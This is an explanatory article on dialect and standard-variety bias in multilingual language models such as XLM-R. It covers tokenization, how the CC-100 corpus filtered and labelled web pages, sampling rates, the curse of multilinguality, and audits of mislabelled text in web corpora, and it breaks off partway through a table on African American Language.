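# Dialect and standard-variety bias in multilingual language models and its effect on low-resource language classification

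## Standard varieties, dialects and multilingual language models

A multilingual language model is a program that learns the patterns of many languages from large collections of text. Most of that text is in standard varieties, the codified forms that schools, governments and publishers use. Far less of it is in dialects such as Bavarian, Swiss German and Egyptian Arabic. A model that sorts texts by topic, sentiment or purpose usually makes more mistakes on a dialect than on the standard variety of the same language. Researchers call this difference in performance the dialect gap.

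*Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) tested models on requests to a virtual assistant, such as "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday". The table gives the Standard German and Bavarian versions. Before a model can process either version, a tokenizer has to split it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list.

| Variety | Sentence | Possible tokens |
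|---|---|---|
| Standard German | Erinnere mich Stephanie am Dienstag anzurufen | Erinner · e · mich · Stephanie · am · Dienstag · an · zu · rufen |
| Bavarian | Erinner mi d Stephanie am Dienstag ozumruafa | Erinner · mi · d · Stephanie · am · Dienstag · o · zum · ru · afa |

The right-hand column is an invented example, since each tokenizer has its own list of pieces. In the German row, the tokenizer keeps "rufen" ("to call") as one piece, which occurs in many other German sentences. In the Bavarian row, it splits the verb into "ru" and "afa", which mean nothing by themselves, next to "zum", which means "to the" in Standard German.

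Human readers can manage both standard and dialect text, though not equally well. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, and 63% found it easy to read dialect text by other people. However, *Saar-Voice* (2026), which documents a speech corpus from Saarbrücken, reports that most dialect speakers read the standard fluently but dialect text rather poorly. The models had more serious trouble. After training only on Standard German requests, the text models correctly classified 93.1% of one set of German test requests, but 59.7% of the same requests in Bavarian.

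### How a variety becomes a standard or a dialect

Linguists use the neutral term "variety" for any distinct form of a language, whether standard, regional or social. The linguist Einar Haugen described how a variety becomes the standard. A community selects one, generally that of its elite. Scholars codify it in grammars and dictionaries, writers and officials extend it to new subjects, and people come to accept it as the norm. The chosen variety need not be better than the others. Norway has two written standards, which parliament gave equal status in 1885. One grew out of the Danish-influenced speech of the urban upper class, and the philologist Ivar Aasen built the other from western rural dialects.

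A dialect is then a variety other than the standard one, but the survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) also applies the word to national varieties and to the speech of social groups.

The line between a dialect and a language is partly political. In 1952 Heinz Kloss proposed two independent tests. A variety is a language by *abstand* (distance) if it differs enough from every other, as Basque does. It is a language by *ausbau* (development) if people have developed it for demanding written uses, and Kloss thought serious non-fiction was the decisive stage. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish pass the ausbau test, although their speakers can largely understand one another. People outside Switzerland generally cannot understand Swiss German, according to *Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects* (2017). It still counts as a dialect because Standard German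 serves as the written language there. Along the Dutch–German border, identical local speech counts as Dutch on one side and German on the other.

Language codes carry these decisions into datasets. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by the corpora, models, tests and reference works that exist for them. Malay, with roughly 250 million speakers by the broadest count, scored 24.12, while Indonesian, which belongs to the same continuum of varieties, ranked 11th. Researchers had filed most of the shared material under the Indonesian code.

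### Why dialects leave less text behind

Swiss children learn Swiss German at home and write High German from primary school onward. This division is common among dialect speakers, and it keeps dialects out of books, newspapers and official websites, but people still write in dialect. In the survey by Blaschke and colleagues, 53% of respondents called their dialect a spoken form poorly suited to writing, but 66% wrote it at least rarely. Dialect writing was most common in text messages (57%), followed by letters and emails (26%), and only 19% used dialect in social media posts. A good part of dialect writing is therefore in private messages, which web crawlers cannot collect. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, with about a third active in dialect preservation, so the wider population may well write less in dialect.

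Spelling is the other difficulty, because writers without a standard dictionary follow their own pronunciation and taste. *Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects* gives five Swiss German spellings of *kleine* ("small"): *chlyni*, *chliini*, *chline*, *chli* and *chlii*. For *Make Every Letter Count*, Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 German words, found the ten most similar-looking words for each in the Bavarian Wikipedia, and had native speakers mark the true equivalents. German words with at least one direct equivalent had 2.61 Bavarian spellings on average. The real average is probably higher, because the method finds only spellings that look like the German word.

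In the survey, 65% of the dialect speakers opposed a standard spelling. Dialects also differ from Standard German in vocabulary and grammar, which a standard spelling would not change. In Saarbrücken, for example, the word for potato is *Grumbier*, while Standard German uses *Kartoffel*. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (Krückl, Blaschke and Plank, 2025) describes two features of Bavarian grammar that appear in the request about Stephanie: an article before a person's name (*d Stephanie*) and a noun-like infinitive after "remind me".

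Like German dialects, varieties of Arabic and Italian lack a standard spelling, as *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) points out, and English once lacked one too. Most of the smaller Germanic languages and dialects in *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) have no written tradition or only a very recent one.

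### Low-resource languages, dialects and minority standards

A low-resource language is a language or variety with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Researchers apply the label loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found the label or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found definitions based variously on political standing, people and devices, existing data and tools, and a community's say in what others build for it.

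Languages described as "low-resource" can be in quite different situations. Quechua has millions of speakers in South America but too little text for building good software, so developers must start by collecting more. Bavarian is also short of text, but it is closely related to German, one of the best-resourced languages in the world, and a model can apply much of what it learned from German. Because the two are so close, however, readers can easily take a claim that a model "supports German" to cover Bavarian as well.

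Basque is a minority language with its own standard variety and no close relative to borrow from. Massoud and Ahmadi found that Basque and Welsh score high for their small populations, which they attribute to organized work by institutions and communities. But *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) reports that spell-checkers, translation systems and language models for Basque mostly serve Standard Basque. A good score on Standard Basque is therefore weak evidence about Basque dialects, much as a good score on German is weak evidence about Bavarian.

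### Two tasks called classification

"Low-resource language classification" can mean deciding what language a text is in. Language identification labels a text with its language, while dialect identification labels it with its variety within one language or a group of closely related languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, used the fastText language identifier together with an in-house one to assign web pages to 100 languages. For the Bavarian request about Stephanie, a language identifier might return "German", or "Bavarian" if its list includes that label. A dialect identifier might have to choose between Bavarian and Swiss German.

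Low-resource language classification can also mean sorting texts written in such a language by topic, sentiment, hatefulness or purpose. Intent classification, for example, assigns a request to the action the user wants, so "delete all alarms" belongs in the class "cancel alarm". Krückl and colleagues tested it on Bavarian from South Tyrol, Upper Bavaria and Munich.

Language identification and request classification are linked through training data. Corpus builders run a language identifier first, and a mislabelled page may be left out of the data used to train a model that later has to classify requests written in Bavarian.

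### From raw text to a classifier

Most classifiers in this field start from an encoder, a model that turns text into numerical representations but does not generate text. XLM-R, which Conneau and colleagues at Facebook AI released in 2019, has long been the usual choice. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) called it "older but still ubiquitous" in *mmBERT*, which presents a successor trained on text in over 1,800 languages.

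XLM-R first tokenizes text with SentencePiece, which works directly on raw text, using a vocabulary of 250,000 pieces shared by all its languages. Each piece has a probability that reflects how often it occurs in the training text. The tokenizer splits each word into the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product, so common words tend to stay whole and unfamiliar spellings tend to break up.

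Pre-training comes next. The training program hides some of the tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Marone and colleagues hid 30% of tokens at first, then 15%, then 5%. Nobody has to label anything, which is why ordinary web text will do. Since English would swamp Swahili if the program drew sentences at random, Conneau and colleagues evened out the languages. If language *i* has a share pᵢ of all sentences, the program samples it at the rate

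qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

with α = 0.3. A language with a thousand times as much text as another then turns up only about eight times as often. The correction works by language label, though, so dialect text that an identifier has filed under German gets no help from it.

Training a model on more languages helps small languages up to a point, because they benefit from related larger ones. Beyond that point, each added language leaves less of the model's capacity for the others. Conneau and colleagues found that increasing the number of languages from 7 to 100 at a fixed model size lowered average accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 71.8% to 67.7%. A larger model recovers some of the loss. They also estimate that pre-training usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text, so training a separate model for each dialect is rarely feasible.

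Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained encoder into a classifier. Developers add a small output layer and train on labelled examples of one task. If **h** is the encoder's vector for a text, the layer computes

p = softmax(W**h** + b)

which gives one probability for each label, and training adjusts W, b and usually the encoder itself so that the correct label receives more of the total. Some teams insert another round of unlabelled text first, known as continued pre-training. One sentiment classifier that Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, evaluated has this history: XLM-R, then parliamentary proceedings in 30 European languages, then fine-tuning on 13,000 labelled examples in seven of them.

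Most dialects have no labelled examples for fine-tuning, so researchers use zero-shot transfer, training a model on one variety and testing it on another. Blaschke and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,500 Standard German requests with ten possible labels, then tested them on 361 German requests and their Bavarian translations. XLM-R was pre-trained without any Bavarian, since its corpus, CC-100, contains none.

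Across all the text and speech set-ups, intent accuracy was between 6.1 and 36.7 percentage points lower on Bavarian than on German. Much of that range comes from the choice of test set. The gap was at least 30.6 points on the 361 requests, but ranged from 6.1 to 29.9 on a second collection, xSID. The text models were already less accurate on the German half of xSID (81.8%), so their accuracy had less room to drop. A dialect gap therefore depends on the model and the test set as well as the dialect, and a single number for Bavarian would be misleading.

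### Classification with a chatbot

A decoder, the kind of model behind chatbots, repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. It can classify without fine-tuning. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a description of the task, a definition of each label and the text to classify, and asked for a single digit that stood for the label. They call this zero-shot too, but here the term means that the prompt contains no labelled examples in any variety.

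Most chatbots matched or beat the fine-tuned encoder on sentiment in parliamentary speeches, but the encoders beat most of the chatbots on topic and genre, where labels follow detailed guidelines. GPT-5 had the best average rank across all the tests (2.29), just ahead of GPT-4o (2.36), with the fine-tuned encoders at 3.21. Marone and colleagues cite analyses in which encoders beat decoders ten times their size at classification. The better choice depends largely on labelled data. An encoder trained on thousands of examples of the exact task is hard to beat and takes little compute to run, while a chatbot can classify texts without any labelled examples.

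The ranking covers models from 2025 and earlier, and stronger chatbots have since appeared. It also tests Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian, which all have standard forms, so it does not show how well the models handle dialects.

### How researchers score the results

Suppose a dialect identifier must sort 100 texts, 90 in Standard German and 10 in Bavarian. It labels 88 of the Standard German texts correctly and mislabels the other 2 as Bavarian. It labels 4 of the Bavarian texts correctly and mislabels the other 6 as Standard German. Its overall accuracy is 92%, but its accuracy on the Bavarian texts is only 40%.

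For any one class, true positives (TP) are texts that the classifier rightly puts in it, false positives (FP) are texts that it wrongly puts there, and false negatives (FN) are members of the class that it misses. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Class | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 90 | 88/94 = 0.94 | 88/90 = 0.98 | 0.96 |
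| Bavarian | 10 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.50 |

There are two common ways to combine the rows. With K classes, N texts in total and nₖ texts in class k:

- macro F1 = (1/K) × Σₖ F1ₖ = (0.96 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.73
- weighted F1 = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × F1ₖ = 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.91

Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, while weighted F1 weights each class by its size. In a two-class set of 100 texts, 90 of them German, a program that labels every text German gets a weighted F1 of 0.85 but a macro F1 of only 0.47. Litschko and colleagues chose macro F1 because "no" was the correct answer for more than four-fifths of the German–Bavarian word pairs they asked chatbots to judge. Some papers also report micro F1, which pools the counts of all classes and equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label.

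Perplexity measures something else, namely how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a dialect version gets probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, the perplexity is 16. The formula fits decoders, which predict tokens from left to right. For an encoder like XLM-R, researchers average over the hidden tokens instead.

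Lower perplexity means that a text is more like the training data. Perplexity is averaged per token, so figures from tokenizers that split the same sentence differently are not directly comparable. Perplexity also does not determine how good a classifier will be. Conneau and colleagues found that XLM-R's results on other tasks kept improving after its perplexity had stopped falling.

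## How CC-100 was built and which varieties it left out

Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R on CC-100, a corpus of web pages in 100 languages. They took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new sample of the web every month. They cleaned and sorted the pages with a procedure from *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019).

CC-100 has an entry for German but none for Bavarian, Low German or Alemannic, the dialect group that includes Swiss German. Some pages in these varieties may still be in the corpus under the German label, and the software may have discarded others. Either could happen under the published steps for building the corpus.

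### Removing repeated paragraphs

A monthly snapshot holds about three billion pages, and repeated paragraphs make up some 70% of the text. Many of these paragraphs are menus, cookie warnings and contact details. The CCNet software lowercases each paragraph, replaces numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short code (a hash) from the result. It treats paragraphs with the same hash as duplicates. Comparing the whole snapshot at once would take too much memory, so the software works through it in blocks of about 3%.

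Removing duplicate text probably helps dialects more than it harms them. A short blog post in Swiss German may come with an English cookie notice and a Standard German menu, which can outweigh the post when software is used to identify the page's language. Wenzek and colleagues tested language identification before and after deduplication on 1% of the February 2019 snapshot. When they identified languages first, many pages in low-resource languages were labelled as English or as having no clear language. Removing duplicates first gave low-resource languages the largest relative gains in pages.

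Deduplication helps only by removing text that recurs elsewhere. If a Swiss newspaper prints an article in Standard German and readers comment in dialect, the article stays on the page because it appears only once. Deduplication may also remove a little dialect text, since two versions of a dialect sentence that differ only in their accents count as duplicates, but whole paragraphs will rarely match that closely.

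### One label for each page

Next, the fastText language identifier gives each page a single label. It uses character n-grams, which are short runs of letters, to score each of 176 languages between 0 and 1. If the best score is above 0.5, the page goes into that language's files. Otherwise the software discards it. The identifier's training text came from Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a collection of example sentences), and SETimes (a set of news articles).

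The scores below are invented, but they show what the rule can do to three pages from the same Swiss German blog.

| Page | German | Alemannic | All other labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post in dialect | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | Kept as Alemannic |
| A post with a long quotation in Standard German | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 | Kept as German |
| A post in an unusual spelling | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 | Discarded |

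The identifier gives the third page a combined score of 0.85 for German and Alemannic, which points clearly to the broad group. The page is still discarded because neither label scores above 0.5 alone. This is less likely to happen to a page in Finnish, which has few close relatives on the list.

A language identifier cannot correctly label a variety that has no label of its own. At best, it assigns the label of a related variety, which *GlotCC* (2024) calls an "out-of-model cousin" error. For the German newspaper page with dialect comments, the label "German" is correct for most of the text, and the comments go into the German files along with the article.

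Wenzek and colleagues do not report how many pages scored below 0.5, or in which languages. They write that a better language identifier would probably find more pages in low-resource languages.

### Scoring pages against Wikipedia

The last step is meant to separate well-written pages from junk. Wenzek and colleagues trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the previous four, based on how often such sequences occur. The software computes each page's perplexity under the model for its language, then sorts the pages into three equal parts: the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail.

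A Bavarian page labelled as German is therefore ranked against Standard German pages by how closely it resembles German Wikipedia. Spellings such as *ozumruafa* will be rare or absent in German Wikipedia, so the page is likely to end up in the tail. Because the cut-offs split each language into thirds, some pages will fall in the tail however good they are.

Wenzek and colleagues noticed that some valid text reaches the tail because its vocabulary is very different from Wikipedia's, and they gave "blog comments with spoken-like text" as one example. They did not mention dialects, but much dialect writing is also speech-like. They kept the tail because they thought some of it could be useful for specific applications.

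Pages labelled as a language outside the 48 are not scored against Wikipedia. Alemannic was presumably one of these excluded languages, because it ranks far below the top 48 by number of pages. If so, an Alemannic page was scored only when the identifier had mistaken it for German.

There is some evidence that low perplexity is a sign of useful text. Wenzek and colleagues trained word vectors on each third and tested them on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". English vectors scored 77.9 when trained on the head and 62.0 when trained on the tail, and Polish vectors scored 65.3 and 59.9. But the test uses standard vocabulary, so it favours text in the standard variety and cannot show whether the tail would have helped a model to read dialect.

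### How CC-100 departed from the published procedure

It is unclear whether CC-100 kept its tail, the third of pages with the worst language model scores. Conneau and colleagues write that they trained a language model for each language and used it to filter documents "as described in" the CCNet paper, but that paper describes sorting pages by score without removing any on that basis. Conneau and colleagues give no threshold and do not say which thirds they used.

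CC-100's size suggests that much of the extracted text was removed. Wenzek and colleagues extracted 532 billion tokens of English and 58.2 billion of German from the February 2019 snapshot alone. CC-100 has 55.6 billion tokens of English, also from one snapshot, and 10.3 billion of German from twelve. The two teams used different tokenizers, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference in English. Dropping the tail would have left about two thirds of the pages, so Conneau and colleagues must have used a stricter cut-off, taken a sample, or removed text some other way. A strict cut-off would have removed dialect pages labelled German at an especially high rate, while a random sample would have removed them at the same rate as other pages.

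Later users of the pipeline did set the tail aside. Together, the company behind the RedPajama-V2 corpus, confirmed in the discussion thread *RPV2 ccnet preprocessing* that it had annotated only the head and middle for quality.

The language labels are uncertain too. Conneau and colleagues do not list the languages of their in-house identifier or explain what happened when it disagreed with fastText. According to the *cc_net* documentation on PyPI, the XLM-R data came from "an internal version" of the tool. The same page shows how to change the language threshold, using 0.3 as the example, so the 0.5 rule may not have applied to CC-100.

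Meta AI (formerly Facebook AI) later documented a larger successor, CC100-XL, much more fully. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes each processing step and gives cut-offs for some of the filters, such as the share of digits and punctuation, but not for the language-model scores. It also describes a second round of language identification on individual paragraphs, which should separate dialect comments from a standard-language article if the identifier has a label for the dialect.

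### Which varieties have an entry

The table compares the pages Wenzek and colleagues found in February 2019 with CC-100's list of languages. Nynorsk is the Norwegian written standard that developed from Ivar Aasen's work.

| Label | Pages | Sentences | Size | Own entry in CC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 105.4 million | 4.25 billion | 164.5 GB | Yes |
| Low German | 16,518 | 380,501 | 11.8 MB | No |
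| Alemannic | 7,615 | 324,334 | 10.0 MB | No |
| Arabic | 7.13 million | 248.7 million | 13.6 GB | Yes |
| Egyptian Arabic | 44,384 | 379,209 | 18.8 MB | No |
| Norwegian | 3.27 million | 158.8 million | 5.5 GB | Yes |
| Nynorsk | 123,371 | 4.7 million | 145.5 MB | No |
| Scottish Gaelic | 10,114 | 225,829 | 9.9 MB | Yes |

There were about 13,800 German pages for each Alemannic page, and 161 Arabic pages for each Egyptian Arabic page. The Egyptian Arabic pages were also shorter, averaging 8.5 sentences against 35 for Arabic, so there were 656 Arabic sentences for each Egyptian Arabic sentence. Bavarian is not listed among the 130 languages with more than 1,000 pages.

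These figures count the labels that the identifier assigned, so the true number of dialect pages could be quite different. The 7,615 pages leave out any Alemannic text that the identifier labeled as German, and they may include German text that it labeled as Alemannic. The figure is low partly because people publish little in dialect, but the identifier's errors could also contribute, and the two effects can't be separated from these counts.

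Lack of text does not explain which varieties were left out, however. Scottish Gaelic had slightly less text than Alemannic and only about half as much as Egyptian Arabic, but it is in CC-100 with 21 million tokens. Nynorsk had almost fifteen times as much text as Scottish Gaelic and was left out. Hausa and Xhosa each had at most 1,000 pages in the February 2019 data, too few for the CCNet table, but both are in CC-100. The in-house identifier probably found most of the Hausa and Xhosa text. If so, the team could add labels where it wanted them.

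CC-100 also divides some languages by script or character encoding, which software can often recognize from the characters alone. Bengali, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu each have a second entry for text in Latin letters, Chinese has separate entries for simplified and traditional characters, and Burmese has two entries for different character encodings. German, Arabic and Norwegian have one entry each, so the corpus does not separate Egyptian from Standard Arabic.

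XLM-R's predecessor, *xlm-mlm-100-1280*, covered more dialects. Its Hugging Face model card lists Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, Egyptian Arabic, Nynorsk, Scots and Sicilian among its 100 languages. That model learned from Wikipedia, where each of these varieties has its own edition, so finding text in them did not require a language identifier. For XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues replaced some languages with "more commonly used ones", such as romanized Hindi and traditional Chinese, but did not discuss the dialects they dropped.

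The older model may not have learned much about those dialects, since small Wikipedias are a poor basis for training. In Conneau and colleagues' tests of single-language models, the Swahili and Urdu models trained on Wikipedia performed about as well as a model with random starting values. Training on web text instead raised the Swahili model's XNLI accuracy from 60.1% to 70.8%. Swahili had a label in the new corpus. A dialect without one lost the small amount of text it had under its own name, though it may have gained some text filed under another label.

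### Why sampling cannot help an unlabelled dialect

The rule that evens out the languages in XLM-R's training comes from Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*. For any two languages a and b, the denominator cancels, so the ratio of their sampling rates q depends only on their shares p of all sentences:

qₐ / q_b = (pₐ / p_b)^α

English has about 2,650 times as many tokens in CC-100 as Scottish Gaelic. With α = 1, which means no correction, the model would see about 2,650 times as much English. Lample and Conneau used α = 0.7 in training, which would bring the ratio down to about 250. XLM-R uses 0.3, and 2,650^0.3 is about 11. (The rule counts sentences, but Conneau and colleagues published only token counts and file sizes, so this is an approximation.)

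The same calculation shows what a label would be worth to a dialect. The table below uses the sentence counts from February 2019.

| Pair | Standard sentences per dialect or Nynorsk sentence | Ratio after sampling, with its own label |
|---|---|---|
| German and Alemannic | 13,100 | 17 |
| German and Low German | 11,200 | 16 |
| Arabic and Egyptian Arabic | 656 | 7 |
| Norwegian and Nynorsk | 34 | 2.9 |

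If the Alemannic sentences are labelled as German, the ratio stays at 13,100 to 1. They also become slightly rarer in training overall, because the rule increases the share of small languages by reducing the share of the largest ones. German is one of the largest, so any dialect text in the German files also appears less often in training.

A label would not have solved everything, because to reach a ratio of 17 to 1, the training program would have to show the model each Alemannic sentence about 760 times as often as each German one, and repetition adds no new words or spellings. Conneau and colleagues also found that lower values of α improved results for Swahili and Urdu but worsened them for English and French, and they chose 0.3 as the best value overall. Their comparison included no dialects in the sense used here, so the best value for dialects could be different.

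### A vocabulary shared by 100 languages

Developers have to fix the list of tokens before training starts. Lample and Conneau learned theirs from a sample of sentences in all the languages, with α = 0.5, so that words from small languages would not be split into single letters. This protection also depends on labels, because Alemannic sentences in the German files enter the sample at the German rate. Whether *chlyni* gets a place on the list then depends on how frequent it is compared with ordinary German words.

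XLM-R's vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, or 2,500 per language if divided equally, whereas the models that Conneau and colleagues trained on single languages had 40,000 each. Related languages can each use more than an equal share because they have many tokens in common. Hindi and Nepali, for example, shared more than 80% of their tokens in a joint vocabulary of 100,000. A dialect also benefits from shared tokens wherever its spelling matches the standard, as with *Dienstag* in the Bavarian request about Stephanie.

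A larger vocabulary helps, but it takes up many of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Conneau and colleagues increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and made the rest of the network narrower to keep the total size constant. Average XNLI accuracy still rose by 2.8 points. In the smaller of the two XLM-R models, the vocabulary accounts for about 192 million of the 270 million parameters.

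*Allocating Large Vocabulary Capacity for Cross-lingual Language Model Pre-training* (2021) proposes estimating how much vocabulary each language needs before building the shared list. This would be fairer to a small language with its own entry, but it would change little for Bavarian, because the method would assess the German files as a single language.

### The curse of multilinguality

One reason to keep the list of languages short is that adding too many to a model of fixed size lowers its accuracy. Conneau and colleagues measured this effect and named it the curse of multilinguality. In their experiment on Wikipedia text, going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all languages, and the average XNLI score was 4.1 points lower with 100 languages than with 7.

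Adding languages hurt larger models less. When Conneau and colleagues widened the network from 768 to 960 units, a model with 30 languages matched the one with 7. A model with 100 languages still fell short at 1,152 units, which they attribute to the vocabulary, held at 150,000 tokens. The drop of 4.1 points therefore has at least two causes, since both the network and the vocabulary were too small for the number of languages.

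More recent measurements make the curse look milder. *ATLAS* (2025) fitted a formula for how a model's prediction error changes with its size, its training data and the number of languages. The exponent for how the need for model capacity grows as languages are added was 0.11, and the corresponding exponent for data was −0.04. The need for capacity therefore grows slowly, and the slightly negative figure for data fits the idea that languages help one another. Enlarging the model did more to offset the curse than adding data.

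The curse of multilinguality is a weak argument against including any one dialect, though a stronger one against adding several hundred varieties to a model the size of XLM-R. When Conneau and colleagues added 93 languages, performance fell by 4.1 points, an average of less than 0.05 points per language, and a close relative of German should need less new capacity than an unrelated language. Neither experiment tested dialects, so any estimate of how much adding Alemannic or Egyptian Arabic would lower performance is a guess.

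### The public copy of CC-100

The public version of CC-100 is, according to its Hugging Face dataset card, "an attempt to recreate" the XLM-R data. A group at the University of Edinburgh built it from the January to December 2018 Common Crawl snapshots, using lists of web addresses and paragraph numbers that Facebook had released.

The public version of CC-100 seems close to the corpus that Conneau and colleagues describe, at least in size. Its dataset card gives exact uncompressed sizes for only three languages. Serbian is about 9.6 GiB and Georgian 9.5, against 9.1 for each in Conneau and colleagues' appendix, while Amharic is 0.87 against 0.8. The public version also includes some extra languages, such as Limburgish, Romansh and Sardinian, with very little text in each. It still lacks Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, Egyptian Arabic and Nynorsk. The card's sections on source data and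 biases contain only a note that more information is needed.

The reconstruction lets outsiders examine the text itself. The published figures don't show how much Bavarian is in the German entry, because the software gave each page one language label and didn't count dialects separately. To measure this, people who know the dialects would have to read a sample of the German pages. The sample would still miss the pages that the software discarded, which are only in the original Common Crawl snapshots.

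## Audits of web corpora and attempts to rebuild them

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples of text from 205 language-specific collections in five public datasets. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, consist of Common Crawl text sorted by language, as does CC-100, which the audit did not cover. The other three pair sentences with translations.

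### An early audit of 205 collections

The volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each collection. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In the translation datasets, they also marked mistranslations. Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines, and in 87, fewer than half the lines were correct.

The table gives the share of lines in the wrong language for OSCAR and mC4.

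| Dataset | Every language counted equally | Languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| OSCAR | 6.3% | 0.5% |

The two averages differ because most of the errors were in small languages. The eight largest languages in mC4 make up 63% of its sentences, and all eight were nearly free of errors. A developer who spot-checked sentences from across the dataset would therefore have found few problems.

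The wrong language was often a larger relative of the right one. Quality was especially poor for small European languages with a big neighbour, such as North Frisian, Neapolitan and Silesian. Other errors came from languages for which the identifier had no label. Much of the text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, an unrelated language from Ghana.

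OSCAR filed Alemannic under the code *als*, which officially means Tosk Albanian, because the Alemannic Wikipedia uses that code. Any tool trained on Wikipedia's language labels can repeat this mistake, as fastText did. Someone searching OSCAR for Alemannic under its official code, *gsw*, would wrongly conclude that the corpus contains none.

These figures are rough. If 10 lines in a sample of 100 are in the wrong language, the true share could be from about 5% to 18%. Some volunteers judged languages they did not speak, using dictionaries and web searches. In one check, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable.

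A bigger gap in the audit is that volunteers had no category for text in the right language but the wrong dialect, and some were unsure how to label it. Kreutzer and colleagues had asked them to be lenient, so a Bavarian line in a German collection could easily have passed as correct. German's near-perfect score therefore doesn't measure how much dialect the German files contain.

Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean the worst collections in CCAligned, a translation dataset, by running a stronger language identifier over them. The median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter also removed most of the good sentences. The Lingala collection went from 8% correct to 80%, but shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

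### Text filed under a neighbour's name

Later audits also found text in the wrong language. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a corpus made by cleaning and combining mC4 and OSCAR. They checked all 654 source websites and labelled each page with the language of its site. About 16% of the text was in Kazakh or Arabic, compared with 33% in OSCAR's own Uyghur files.

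Kazakhs in China write their language in Arabic script, as Uyghurs do, while Kazakhs in Kazakhstan mostly use Cyrillic. The text labeled Kazakh in CulturaX included 18 GB in Cyrillic and none in Arabic script. But when Zhang and colleagues re-sorted the 403 MB labeled Uyghur, they found that 65 MB was Kazakh and only 338 MB was Uyghur. CC-100's German files could likewise contain mislabeled Bavarian.

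Sorting by website works for Uyghur because there are few Uyghur sites and each is mostly in one language. It would miss Swiss German comments under a Standard German newspaper article.

Closely related languages are still a problem in newer corpora. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Fluent speakers inspected samples in 23 of those languages, averaging 348 documents per language. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

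| Language | Documents in the wrong language |
|---|---|
| German | 0–1% |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 0–3% |
| Croatian | 6–12% |
| Asturian | 19–31% |
| Bosnian | 66–75% |

Most of the "Bosnian" documents were in Serbian, and the Asturian files often contained Spanish, even though the team had trained its identifier on extra Asturian text. Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that a short text can be acceptable in both, which makes the Bosnian figure somewhat less alarming. The Spanish in the Asturian files is more clearly an error. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) presents a successor to that identifier, designed for closely related languages. As in the 2021 audit, the inspectors had no separate category for dialect, so the German result cannot settle the question about Bavarian.

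### African American Language in English corpora

The most detailed recent audit of a single dialect is *Data Caricatures*, in which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open, mostly English corpora for African American Language. Many African Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can say "He be driving" for something he does habitually, and can leave out "is" in "He at home".

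Deas and colleagues had billions of documents, too many to read, so they used a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets. It gives each text a probability for each of several varieties, and they counted a document as African American Language if that was the most likely label. They analysed eight corpora in full and took a 250 GB sample from each of the four largest.

| Corpus | Share labelled African American Language |
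|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 before its blocklist | 0.11% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |

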